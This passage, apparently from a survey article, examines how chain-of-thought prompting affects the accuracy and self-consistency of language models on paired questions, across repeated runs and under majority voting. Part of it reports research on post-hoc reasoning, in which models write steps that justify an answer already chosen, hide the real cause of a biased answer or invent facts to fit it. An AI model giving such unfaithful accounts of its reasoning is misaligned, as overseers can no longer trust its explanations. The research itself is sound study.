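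On TRACIE, GPT-4o gave one more right answer in 1,000 with steps than without, but contradicted itself on 27 more pairs. The number of pairs with both answers right fell by 13 and the number with both wrong fell by 14, so the two changes almost cancelled out in the accuracy score. For one model, a difference of 27 pairs in 500 is near the limit of what chance could produce. But steps also raised inconsistency in Llama-3-70B (from 29.6% to 31.8%) and GPT-4o-mini (from 38.2% to 42.7%), and lowered it only in Llama-3-8B, so they seem to add contradictions in some cases and remove them in others.

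In Kim and Hwang's full results, which cover four models and three datasets, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy in ten of twelve comparisons and lowered inconsistency in seven. Inconsistency and accuracy did not both fall in any of the twelve. These results are more favorable to chain-of-thought prompting than Kim and Hwang's statement that it is not usually effective and often makes performance worse.

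Reflection made Llama-3-8B more consistent but less accurate on TempEvalQA-Bi. Its inconsistency fell from 57.6% to 44.6%, but its accuracy per question also fell, from 65.4% to 63.6%. These figures imply that the share of pairs with both answers right rose from about 37% to 41%, while the share with both wrong rose from about 6% to 14%. Correct pairs made up only a little over a third of the reduction in inconsistent pairs, and they would have had to make up half to keep accuracy unchanged.

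### Counterfactual-consistency prompting

The method that did best in this comparison makes the model consider the opposite question before it answers. (Kim and Hwang call the opposite question "counterfactual".) It has three steps:

1. The model receives a question, such as whether a couple married before they moved to Maine, and writes its opposite, whether they married after they moved.
2. The model answers the opposite question, with a short explanation.
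3. With that question and answer still in the prompt, the model answers the original question. Only this answer counts.

Kim and Hwang describe the last step as re-weighting the probabilities of the answers:

$$P(Y) = f\big(P(Q, Y),\ P(Q^{c_1}, Y^{c_1}),\ \ldots,\ P(Q^{c_n}, Y^{c_n})\big)$$

where *Q* is the original question, *Y* its answer, and the terms with a superscript *c* are the opposite questions and their answers. In practice nobody computes these weights. The function *f* is the language model itself, which reads its earlier answer and may or may not follow it.

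That freedom seems to help, because Llama-3-8B did worse when Kim and Hwang reversed its answer to the opposite question and used that as the final answer. If the first answer is wrong, the reversed one is wrong too, whereas the full method gives the model a chance to reconsider.

GPT-4o's inconsistency on TempEvalQA-Bi fell from 17.4% with ordinary steps to 8.0% with this method. The procedure does not guarantee such a fall, because it handles the two questions in a test pair separately, and the model could still contradict itself by answering "yes" to both.

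The method also raised accuracy. On TRACIE, GPT-4o gave 74 fewer inconsistent pairs of answers than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Pairs with both answers right rose by 65 and pairs with both wrong rose by nine, so the gain in correct pairs equalled 88% of the net fall in inconsistent ones. The method had the highest accuracy and the lowest inconsistency for every model on all three datasets. It needs three calls to the model per question, compared with 40 samples for the vote.

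Kim and Hwang report only single runs, so the smaller differences may not be stable. When GPT-4o-mini answered the opposite question without first writing it in a separate prompt, its inconsistency on TempEvalQA-Bi was 27.7%, compared with 29.0% for ordinary steps and 19.6% for the full method. Adding more opposite questions made Llama-3-8B less consistent than adding just one. The method also did not help on questions with explicit dates. On a test of comparing time expressions, Llama-3-8B scored 74.0% with ordinary steps and 67.3% with the new method.

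### Related tests of newer models

Research published in 2026 mostly addresses other questions about time, so it doesn't directly show how today's reasoning models would do on the 224 pairs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Token Matters*, report that changing "before" to "after" can still lead to inconsistent answers. They traced the models' answers to a small number of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. Some of these heads focus on words such as "before" and "after". Adjusting the strength of that focus improved performance, which suggests that some errors come from giving these words too little weight.

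Long chains of thought do appear to help with chronology. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked models including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sort shuffled historical events that the models already knew. Performance dropped quickly as the tasks became more complex, but extended reasoning improved it greatly. The experiment tested knowledge from training, not how well models read an article, and sorting a list in one go gives a model little opportunity to contradict itself.

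A closer relative is the October 2026 study by Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave five models 360 short narratives and asked for the relation between every two events, choosing from 13 possibilities such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". Each pair appeared in both directions, so a model that put A before B also had to put B after A. Four of the models used a medium level of reasoning and gave enough readable answers to compare:

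| Model | Pairs with contradictory directions | Wrong among answered relations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6% | 41.5% |

DeepSeek's model almost never contradicted itself, yet about a quarter of its answers were wrong. GPT-6-Luna contradicted itself about twenty times as often, but its error rate was only slightly higher. Qwen's model contradicted itself more often than Gemini's but made slightly fewer errors. The error rates are not strictly comparable, because each model left different relations unanswered, and Sakhawat and colleagues had not yet measured how often human annotators agree on the full set.

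Consistency was also easier to achieve here than on TempEvalQA-Bi. The model wrote both directions in one output, so it could produce the second answer by reversing the first. The 2023 test put each question in a separate prompt.

An older result shows a similar pattern, though it compares paraphrases instead of opposite directions. In *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models*, Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had models complete sentences about what came immediately before or after something, such as the album Linkin Park released just after another one. GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion parameters, gave the same completion to both paraphrases in 64.87% of pairs, but its factual accuracy was 3.63%.

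Sakhawat and colleagues also tested whether removing contradictions would correct the errors. They used a program to find a fully consistent set of relations that kept as many of a model's answers as possible. This changed accuracy on the relations the models had answered by at most 2.5 points, and by less than 0.1 points for DeepSeek's model, which had few contradictions left to remove.

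## How written steps remove contradictions and how they add them

Sakhawat and colleagues removed contradictions with a program that worked on finished answers. A chain of thought acts earlier, by changing the text from which the model computes its answer, so it can remove or introduce errors as well as contradictions. A model usually answers paired questions in separate prompts, so the outcome depends on the steps it writes for each question.

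### One pair of questions, with and without steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, whether Robert Jordan's novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves* and, in a separate prompt, whether *House of Leaves* is longer than *The Great Hunt*. *House of Leaves* is longer, so the correct answers are "no" and "yes".

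A model that answers directly has to produce one of these words immediately. Its choice can be influenced by what it learned in training about the books' lengths, but also by things unrelated to length, such as which book the question mentions first or the general preference for "yes" that some models have.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much such cues matter. They asked ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare two things by a quantity, such as two rivers by length or two buildings by height. They also asked each model for the numbers. Ranking the pairs by the numbers the models gave would have been substantially more accurate than the models' own choices, so the models often had the information they needed and didn't use it.

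The researchers then selected comparisons in which the possible cues varied independently. Of the surface cues, order of mention had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, was about twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position the model tended to choose. Popularity had a smaller effect, with accuracy roughly 10 to 25% higher in relative terms when the larger thing was also the more popular one.

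These two cues affect consistency differently. If a model favors whichever river comes first, swapping the rivers changes its answer, so it contradicts itself. If it favors the more famous river, it gives the same answer in either order, even when that river is the shorter one.

With a chain of thought, Gemini wrote that *House of Leaves* has around 700 pages, gave a figure for *The Great Hunt*, compared the two and answered. Its answer then depended on those figures as well as on the question. Once the text contains "700 > 600", a bias toward "yes" or "no" has much less influence on the answer.

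*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) used simple classifiers, called probes, to read the final answer from a model's internal activations at each layer. In a model that answered without written steps, the answer became readable only gradually, in the middle and later layers. In a model that had already written its steps, the answer was readable at every layer, which suggests that the model had done most of the work of finding it while writing the steps.

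For the two books, suppose that *House of Leaves* always gets about 700 pages and that the model follows its own figures. Four outcomes are possible:

| *The Great Hunt*, when asked if it is longer | *The Great Hunt*, when asked if *House of Leaves* is longer | Answers | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 pages | 600 pages | no, yes | both right |
| 800 pages | 800 pages | yes, no | consistently wrong |
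| 800 pages | 600 pages | yes, yes | inconsistent |
| 600 pages | 800 pages | no, no | inconsistent |

The answers are compatible whenever both figures fall on the same side of 700. They don't have to be correct. If each chain puts *The Great Hunt* below 700 pages with probability *p*, regardless of how the question is worded, then

$$A = p^2, \qquad I = 2p(1-p), \qquad W = (1-p)^2$$

and accuracy per question is simply *p*. At *p* = 0.9, 81% of pairs are right, 18% inconsistent and 1% consistently wrong. At *p* = 0.1, the inconsistency rate is still 18%, but 81% of pairs are consistently wrong. A firmly held false figure therefore produces as much consistency as a firmly held true one.

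This can also make contradictions and accuracy fall together, as may have happened in some models in the 2023 before-and-after test. Suppose a model always says "yes" when answering directly, so all its pairs of answers are inconsistent and half its answers are right. When it writes out steps, it compares page counts but correctly identifies the smaller one only 40% of the time. Its inconsistency rate falls from 100% to 48%, and its accuracy falls from 50% to 40%.

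Lehmann and colleagues got better results when they let three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, and consistency rose by almost the same amount. Consistency here means agreement between a model's choices and the numbers it gave when asked for them directly. The researchers kept those numbers fixed, so consistency rose because the choices matched them more often. The effects of order and fame almost disappeared in the two larger models, but order still had a large effect in Qwen3-1.7B.

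If a model always followed the numbers it wrote, its answers would be as accurate as those numbers. Steps of this kind can close the gap between the information a model has learned and the answers it gives, but any false number would lead to the same wrong answer each time. In practice, the Qwen3 models still often gave answers that contradicted their own numbers.

### Steps that justify a choice already made

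To find out why, Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the chains. In many of them, the model seemed to settle on an answer before it had produced any numbers. Asked whether the Breg or the Krka is the shorter river, Qwen3-32B first wrote that the Krka is a bit longer. It then gave lengths of about 70 km for the Krka and "maybe around 30 kilometers" for the Breg, and added that a longer river would have more features such as waterfalls, for which the Krka is famous. The answer was right, but it contradicted the lengths the model had given when asked directly, 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka. This explains how written steps can fail to remove a contradiction, but the researchers didn't count how often it happened, so it is unclear how much of the remaining inconsistency comes from it.

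*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning produced after the conclusion has been established, and tests for it by cutting the chain off after each sentence and asking the model for its answer. If the later sentences no longer change the answer, the model probably wrote them to support it. The steps may not have caused the final answer, even though they come before it in the text.

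Arcuschin and colleagues recount a related problem that Turpin and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. Turpin's team worded prompts in ways that biased a model's answers, and the model's explanations did not reveal the real source of the bias.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of two-choice question. For each model, they trained a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations just before the first step. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, sports and social behavior, but only from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

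Cox and colleagues then pushed the model's activations toward the opposite answer while it was writing. This often changed the final answer, and did so more effectively than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. In one case, a model that had reasoned correctly about a sports sentence wrote after the push that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and based its conclusion on that. In other cases, the model still stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

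Logical deduction was also where the steps helped most. They raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, from 65.4% to 89.6% on those questions, whereas its accuracy on social behavior fell from 89.8% to 88.6%. Steps seem to help most when the model can't get the answer without them. Otherwise they tend to repeat the direct answer at greater length, and if the two direct answers in a pair contradict each other, the contradiction remains, with each answer now supported by an argument.

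The text of a chain can still override the model's initial choice, whether that corrects the answer or makes it wrong. When Cox and colleagues replaced a correct chain with a misleading one, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though it could answer most of those questions without any steps.

Post-hoc reasoning is more common in some models and on some questions than others. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied analytical and commonsense problems and often found post-hoc reasoning in ordinary instruction-tuned models and in reasoning models. Models that had learned to reason from another model's outputs, by contrast, relied heavily on their steps. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stay the same with and without steps mostly on questions where the model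 has a strong prior belief. Steps are therefore least likely to correct a false belief on the questions where the model answers most consistently.

### How often the contradiction survives

The questions about the two novels come from a set of 4,834 pairs of questions that Arcuschin and colleagues built to look for contradictions in ordinary comparisons, such as which of two films came out later or which of two places is further south. They asked each model to think step by step and collected ten answers to each question. Most of the models readily gave plausible reasons, and some gave plausible reasons for answering "yes" to both questions in a pair or "no" to both.

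The researchers flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. The share of correct answers had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. The model had to lean toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points on all questions of that type. And the question with more errors had to be the one on which this lean pointed to the wrong answer. These are some of the results:

| Model | Flagged pairs |
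|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

A model that contradicts itself occasionally, in no particular direction, would not meet the conditions, so these figures are not inconsistency rates and the true number of contradictions must be higher. The researchers also did not collect direct answers for comparison. The table therefore shows that systematic contradictions can still occur when models reason step by step, but not whether the steps made them more or less common.

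The contradictions it does count are not random noise. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the researchers varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1. They also collected many more answers to the flagged questions from the eight models with the lowest rates, and on average about three quarters of the pairs still met the conditions.

There is some evidence that the model leans toward "yes" or "no" before it writes any steps. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best of many probes on the model's activations explained about two thirds of the variation in how often different types of question got a "yes". Arcuschin and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and acknowledge that rewording the question may instead change which facts the model recalls.

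In some pairs of questions, the facts stayed the same but the reasoning changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared latitudes and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200. In many of those answers, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, an objection it had not raised when comparing latitudes led to "no".

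Across the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, the median share in which the model switched arguments like this without changing any facts was 18%. A difference in recall can't explain those cases. (Another language model sorted the pairs into these categories, and it agreed only moderately with a second one on the finer distinctions, so the percentages are approximate.)

### When the facts change with the question

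More often, the stated facts changed from one question to the other. In the median model, this alone accounted for 52% of the flagged pairs. For example, when asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of ten answers. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it gave *The Great Hunt* around 600 pages in all ten.

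At least 70% of random pairs of these answers are contradictory. If the page count were drawn without regard to the question, the expected share would follow the formula above, 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can never exceed 50%. Unless the excess is luck in a small sample, the wording of the question must have affected the number.

The same thing happened with a fact the model had not learned. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, whether Subhash Ghai's film *Taal* came out later than Velu Prabakaran's *Puratchikkaaran*, and then asked the reverse. It answered "yes" 25 times out of 25 to the first question and 23 times out of 25 to the second. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it dated *Puratchikkaaran* to 1990 in one chain, which made *Taal* the later film, and to 2013 in another, which made *Taal* the earlier one.

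When the researchers asked only for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model's reply without extended thinking was that it had no specific information. With extended thinking, five attempts produced dates from 1987 to 2013. About a third of the chains in the comparison included some uncertainty about dates, but none of the final responses did. The steps replaced a missing fact with a definite one, which varied between chains.

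More reasoning can add contradictions. Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens increased the number of flagged pairs from 2 to 12, out of 4,834. The model answered "unknown" at least once in ten tries on 27.1% of the questions with the lower limit, compared with 6.5% with the higher limit. About 80% of the pairs flagged at the higher limit had included such an answer at the lower one. Very few pairs were flagged, but they show how a model can become less consistent by answering questions it previously declined.

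Allowing models to answer "N/A" lowered the rate from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 2.17% to 1.03% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but raised it slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking.

A model can contradict itself about the facts and still give consistent answers. GPT-4o was asked whether Zhao E, a woman from ancient China, died before Bernard degli Uberti, an Italian cardinal who died in 1133. In all ten answers it described Zhao E as a figure from the Eastern Han dynasty, which ended in 220, and correctly answered "yes". In six of its ten answers to the reversed question, it described her as a 12th-century poet. Only three of those ten answers were wrong, because the model often dated the poet's death to just before Bernard's, in one case to 1131. Checking only whether the final answers match would miss the factual errors behind the correct ones.

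A model's chain of thought sometimes contains more accurate facts than its direct answers. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 meters and Grand Colombier at 1,686, wrongly making Mount Davis the higher mountain. In its chain of thought, it gave about 1,482 and 1,547 meters and correctly named Mount Davis as the lower one. Lehmann and colleagues' measure counts this choice as inconsistent because it disagrees with the direct answers. Some of the inconsistency that remained after the Qwen3 models reasoned may therefore come from steps that improved on their first estimates.

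All these questions require the model to recall facts. In the before-and-after test, the prompt instead included an article with the relevant information, so the model had to find and interpret dates more than recall them. That should make the facts it uses more consistent across questions, though it can still interpret the same passage differently in two chains.

### Assumptions that the question does not support

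A chain can also go wrong by adding a premise that sounds reasonable but is false. *ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, 2026) tested this with questions about dynamical systems, which are mathematical descriptions of how something changes over time. Chaotic systems can look random, but exact rules determine their behavior, so a model that confuses chaos with randomness will make errors in logic.

The benchmark has 621 yes-or-no questions about 30 systems and a fixed set of rules connecting their properties. For example, every chaotic system is deterministic, and every chaotic system is sensitive to its starting conditions. The rules do not work in reverse, so a system can be sensitive to its starting conditions without being chaotic. Some questions form dialogues of three to six turns, and a dialogue counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. Thomas ran two of the models with and without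 a request for steps:

| Model and prompt | Questions right | Dialogues entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 94.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4, with steps | 88.2% | 53.1% |
| LLaMA-3 70B, direct answer | 91.6% | 75.5% |
| LLaMA-3 70B, with steps | 89.5% | 65.3% |

GPT-4 gave about 36 fewer correct answers with written steps, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. LLaMA-3 gave about 13 fewer, which could more easily be chance. Thomas suggests that the longer outputs introduced unsupported assumptions, such as treating "random-looking" as "random", and made the models more likely to apply rules in reverse. This interpretation is plausible, but the paper does not count how many of the new errors came from either cause.

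Thomas also infers from the larger drop in the dialogue scores that steps especially harm coherence across turns. This inference has less support, because the loss of ordinary accuracy is enough to explain the drop. As Thomas points out, if each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a dialogue of *T* turns is entirely right with probability *p* to the power *T*. For GPT-4, lowering *p* from 0.94 to 0.882 would reduce that probability by 14 points with three turns and by 22 with six. The actual drop was 16.3 points, which is between those two figures.

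For LLaMA-3, the same calculation predicts a drop of 5 to 8 points, and the actual drop was 10.2. But all the dialogue percentages in the table are consistent with a total of 49 dialogues, so the difference between 8 and 10 points is about one dialogue. The experiment is fair evidence that written steps can lower accuracy on questions a model already answers well. It provides little evidence about whether the steps also make a model contradict itself more often than its extra errors would imply, because the dialogue score requires correct answers.

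Both models are now old, and a larger follow-up, *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026), did not settle the matter. Its only test of step-by-step prompting used the small model LLaMA 3.1-8B on 135 of the hardest questions, and for 123 of them the output contained no readable final answer.

### Variation from one run to the next

Written steps can also make a model agree with itself less often when it is asked the same question repeatedly. A direct answer to a multiple-choice question involves little more than one random draw, for the letter of the option. A chain of thought involves a draw for every token, and an unusual word or a calculation error early on can change the final answer.

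In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and another said "Think step by step." The researchers recorded each model's average accuracy and the number of questions it answered correctly in all 25 runs.

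Among the five models without built-in reasoning, writing out steps generally raised average accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, at 13.5 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.7. GPT-4o-mini gained 4.4 points, which could have been chance. The share of questions that a model answered correctly every time rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o, but it fell for the other three models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash. The largest fall was 17.2 points, a net loss of 34 questions, for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

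A perfect record over 25 runs is a very demanding standard. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent, the probability of 25 correct answers is

$$p^{25}$$

This is 78% at *p* = 0.99, 47% at 0.97, and 7% at 0.9. A single bad run can therefore end a question's perfect record.

Suppose that a model always gets 50 of 100 questions right with direct answers and always gets the other 50 wrong. Steps lower its accuracy on the easy questions to 97% but raise it on the hard ones to 20%:

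| | Direct answers | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 50 easy questions | 100% | 97% |
| Accuracy on the 50 hard questions | 0% | 20% |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 58.5% |
| Questions right in all 25 runs (expected) | 50 | about 23 |

The average rises by 8.5 points, but the number of perfect records falls by more than half. Meincke and colleagues interpret their results as showing that written steps help with difficult questions but occasionally introduce errors on questions the model would otherwise get right.

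The invented example also shows that a model's answers can agree less often across runs as a side effect of improvement. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, two runs now disagree about 6% of the time on an easy question and 32% on a hard one. Most of the new disagreement comes from questions that the model used to get wrong every time. The steps are worth having for someone who needs a single answer, and a majority vote would restore the correct answer to nearly all the easy questions. But someone who runs the same task thousands of times and can't tolerate any failures might be better off with direct answers.

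The three reasoning models in the Wharton study gained little from being asked to reason. The average score rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini answered correctly every time also fell, by 13.1 percentage points. These models may reason without being asked, so the comparison measures only the effect of asking.

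Some measures make the variation look more serious than it is. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calculates what share of a model's error comes from variation between samples, and finds that the share rises with the length of the reasoning. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) criticizes this measure. Its approximations imply that, for a single question,

$$\text{share} \approx \frac{1-\hat{p}_m}{1-\hat{p}_g}$$

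where *p* with the subscript *m* is the fraction of samples that give the model's most common answer, and *p* with the subscript *g* is the fraction that give the correct one. If the most common answer is correct, the two fractions are equal and the share is 1. A model that is right 97% of the time then gets the same score as one that is right 40% of the time, with its errors scattered over other answers. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.

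So this share can rise because a model has become more accurate. Its link with reasoning length is also hard to interpret, because models tend to reason longest on the questions they find hardest. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that the share fell when models were given a larger reasoning budget.

Averages over a whole benchmark can hide variation in individual answers. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) breaks down the variance in results across models, reasoning strategies and tasks, and attributes only about 1% of it to repeating a run. That figure appears to cover only changes in a run's overall score. If one question goes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the score stays the same, and the changes would count toward the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

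Newer models show the same gap between average accuracy and reliable accuracy, but on a smaller scale. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, wrote 100 questions that are easy for people but invite a wrong answer, such as whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to get a boat repaired. Two models answered them with and without an extended thinking mode:

| Model | Accuracy | Right in every run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
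| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 80.3% | 74% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 74.0% | 64% | 10.0 points |

Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three. A model that answers a question correctly 97% of the time has a 91% chance of getting it right three times in a row, but only a 74% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. The gaps would therefore probably be wider with more runs, and they can't be compared with the Wharton study's results for 25 runs.

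Over three runs, thinking gave Claude nine more correct answers and three more questions with a perfect record, so the gain equals all the answers to three questions. GPT-5.4 gained ten correct answers but only one more question with a perfect record. Its correct answers on questions it sometimes got wrong rose from 23 to 30, a small change that could be due to chance.

The effect also varied with the type of question. With thinking, both models did better on questions about what a speaker really means, by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 for Claude. But thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions that invite common mistakes about physics, and Claude's by 20 points on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word. Tang attributes such losses to overthinking, in which the model's first answer is right and further reasoning leads it to a wrong one. Each category has only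 five questions, so with three runs the largest of these losses is four answers out of fifteen.

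## Majority voting over many chains of thought

When a model reasons in steps, different runs can end in different answers. This variation is a drawback for someone who needs the same answer every time, but majority voting uses it.

### The procedure

The method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that leads it to write out steps. For arithmetic, they used eight solved examples.
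2. Sample *N* chains separately at a temperature above zero. They used 40 chains and a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.
3. Extract the final answer from each chain. For arithmetic, their program took the first number after the words "The answer is".
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

If *a* with the subscript *i* is the answer from chain *i*, the vote returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

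The term inside the sum is 1 if chain *i* ended in answer *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for *a*. The answer with the most votes wins, even if it doesn't have more than half of them.

One example question asks how far Henry travels between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, if he first stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. PaLM's greedy chain left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Majority voting counts these two chains as two votes for 25.

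The earlier formula adds up an answer's probability over every possible chain, which statisticians call marginalizing over the chains. Nobody can list every chain, but the share of sampled chains that end in a given answer estimates that total, just as a poll estimates an election result.

This is why voting is used with written steps. If a direct answer is a single token, such as "yes", greedy decoding already returns the most probable answer, and a vote over many samples could only return the same one. With written steps, the greedy answer and the majority answer can differ, as in the earlier example with three chains.

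### Votes between two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain gives the right one with probability *p*, independently of the other chains. For an odd number of votes, the vote is right if more than half the chains are:

$$P(\text{vote is right}) = \sum_{k > N/2} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

With *p* = 0.6 and five votes, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68.3%. With *p* = 0.4, the same calculation gives 31.7%.

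| Chains in the vote | Chance that the vote is right, *p* = 0.6 | Chance that the vote is right, *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 41 | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

The two columns always add up to 100%, so voting over any number of chains would give 50% accuracy on a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of question.

Paired questions can produce this mixture. The model from the earlier example, which answers "yes" 60% of the time to both a "before" question and its "after" partner, is right 60% of the time on one and 40% on the other. In the next table, repeat agreement is how often two separate votes on the same question give the same answer.

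| Chains in each vote | Accuracy per question | Repeat agreement | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 50% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 41 | 50% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 101 | 50% | 95.9% | 95.9% |

Repeat agreement and the inconsistency rate are equal here because both are the chance that two votes with the same probability of "yes" give the same answer. Voting makes this model's answers far more stable from one run to the next, but it also makes the model give contradictory answers on nearly every pair and doesn't improve its accuracy.

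### When wrong answers scatter

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. If each chain has a 35% chance of reaching the right answer and a 5% chance of reaching each of thirteen wrong ones, 40 chains give the right answer about 14 votes and each wrong answer about two, so the right answer almost always wins. But if the right answer has 35%, one wrong answer has 40%, and the remaining 25% is scattered among others, the right answer loses about 64% of the time with 40 chains and about 97% of the time with 1,000.

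A single chain is equally accurate in both cases, but the errors agree with each other to different degrees. Wang and colleagues designed the method on the hypothesis that correct reasoning tends to agree on the final answer more than incorrect reasoning does.

Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, calculated how much the spread of wrong answers can affect a majority vote. In their example, a model answers correctly 30% of the time, incorrectly 60% of the time, and gives no usable answer the remaining 10%. A vote over 16 chains is right 7.4% of the time if there is only one wrong answer, and 88.7% of the time if the errors are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers. They also proved that merging several wrong answers into one can never improve the vote's accuracy.

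Their experiment with Word16, a word-sorting task, is evidence that this matters in practice. They reordered the input separately for each sample to make the model less likely to repeat the same mistake. Voting accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, rose by 21.1 percentage points, although the accuracy of its single answers hardly changed.

Wrong answers also tend to differ from one another in ordinary mathematics problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzed 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small Meta model. The right answer made up more than half of the samples for only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer for 45%. A single sample was right about 27% of the time.

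On yes-or-no questions, all the wrong answers are the same, so the wrong votes are not split. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) therefore treats two possible answers as the worst case for voting. This may partly explain why voting did not raise GPT-4o's accuracy on TRACIE in Kim and Hwang's test.

### What more votes converge on

As the number of chains grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability of the model giving that answer, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Bay and Yearick prove this from the law of large numbers. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proves a similar result for voting that stops once one answer has a clear enough lead. On a benchmark, accuracy approaches the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is correct.

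How quickly this happens depends mainly on the lead of the most probable answer over the second. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, show that with *k* possible answers and a lead of Δ,

$$P(\text{vote misses the most probable answer}) \le (k-1)\, e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$$

For a 60–40 split, Δ is 0.2, and 150 chains are enough to find the more probable answer with 95% certainty. This bound is conservative, since the exact calculation gives about 65. For a 51–49 split, the lead is one tenth the size and the bound is a hundred times larger, about 15,000 chains.

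A better analysis could not remove this squared dependence. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that with fewer than about 1/Δ² chains, the vote still has a substantial chance of failing on some questions. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had already used a similar estimate, 4/Δ², to explain why voting stops improving fairly early. Most questions with a clear leading answer are settled after a few dozen votes, and the close ones need far more than anyone is likely to sample.

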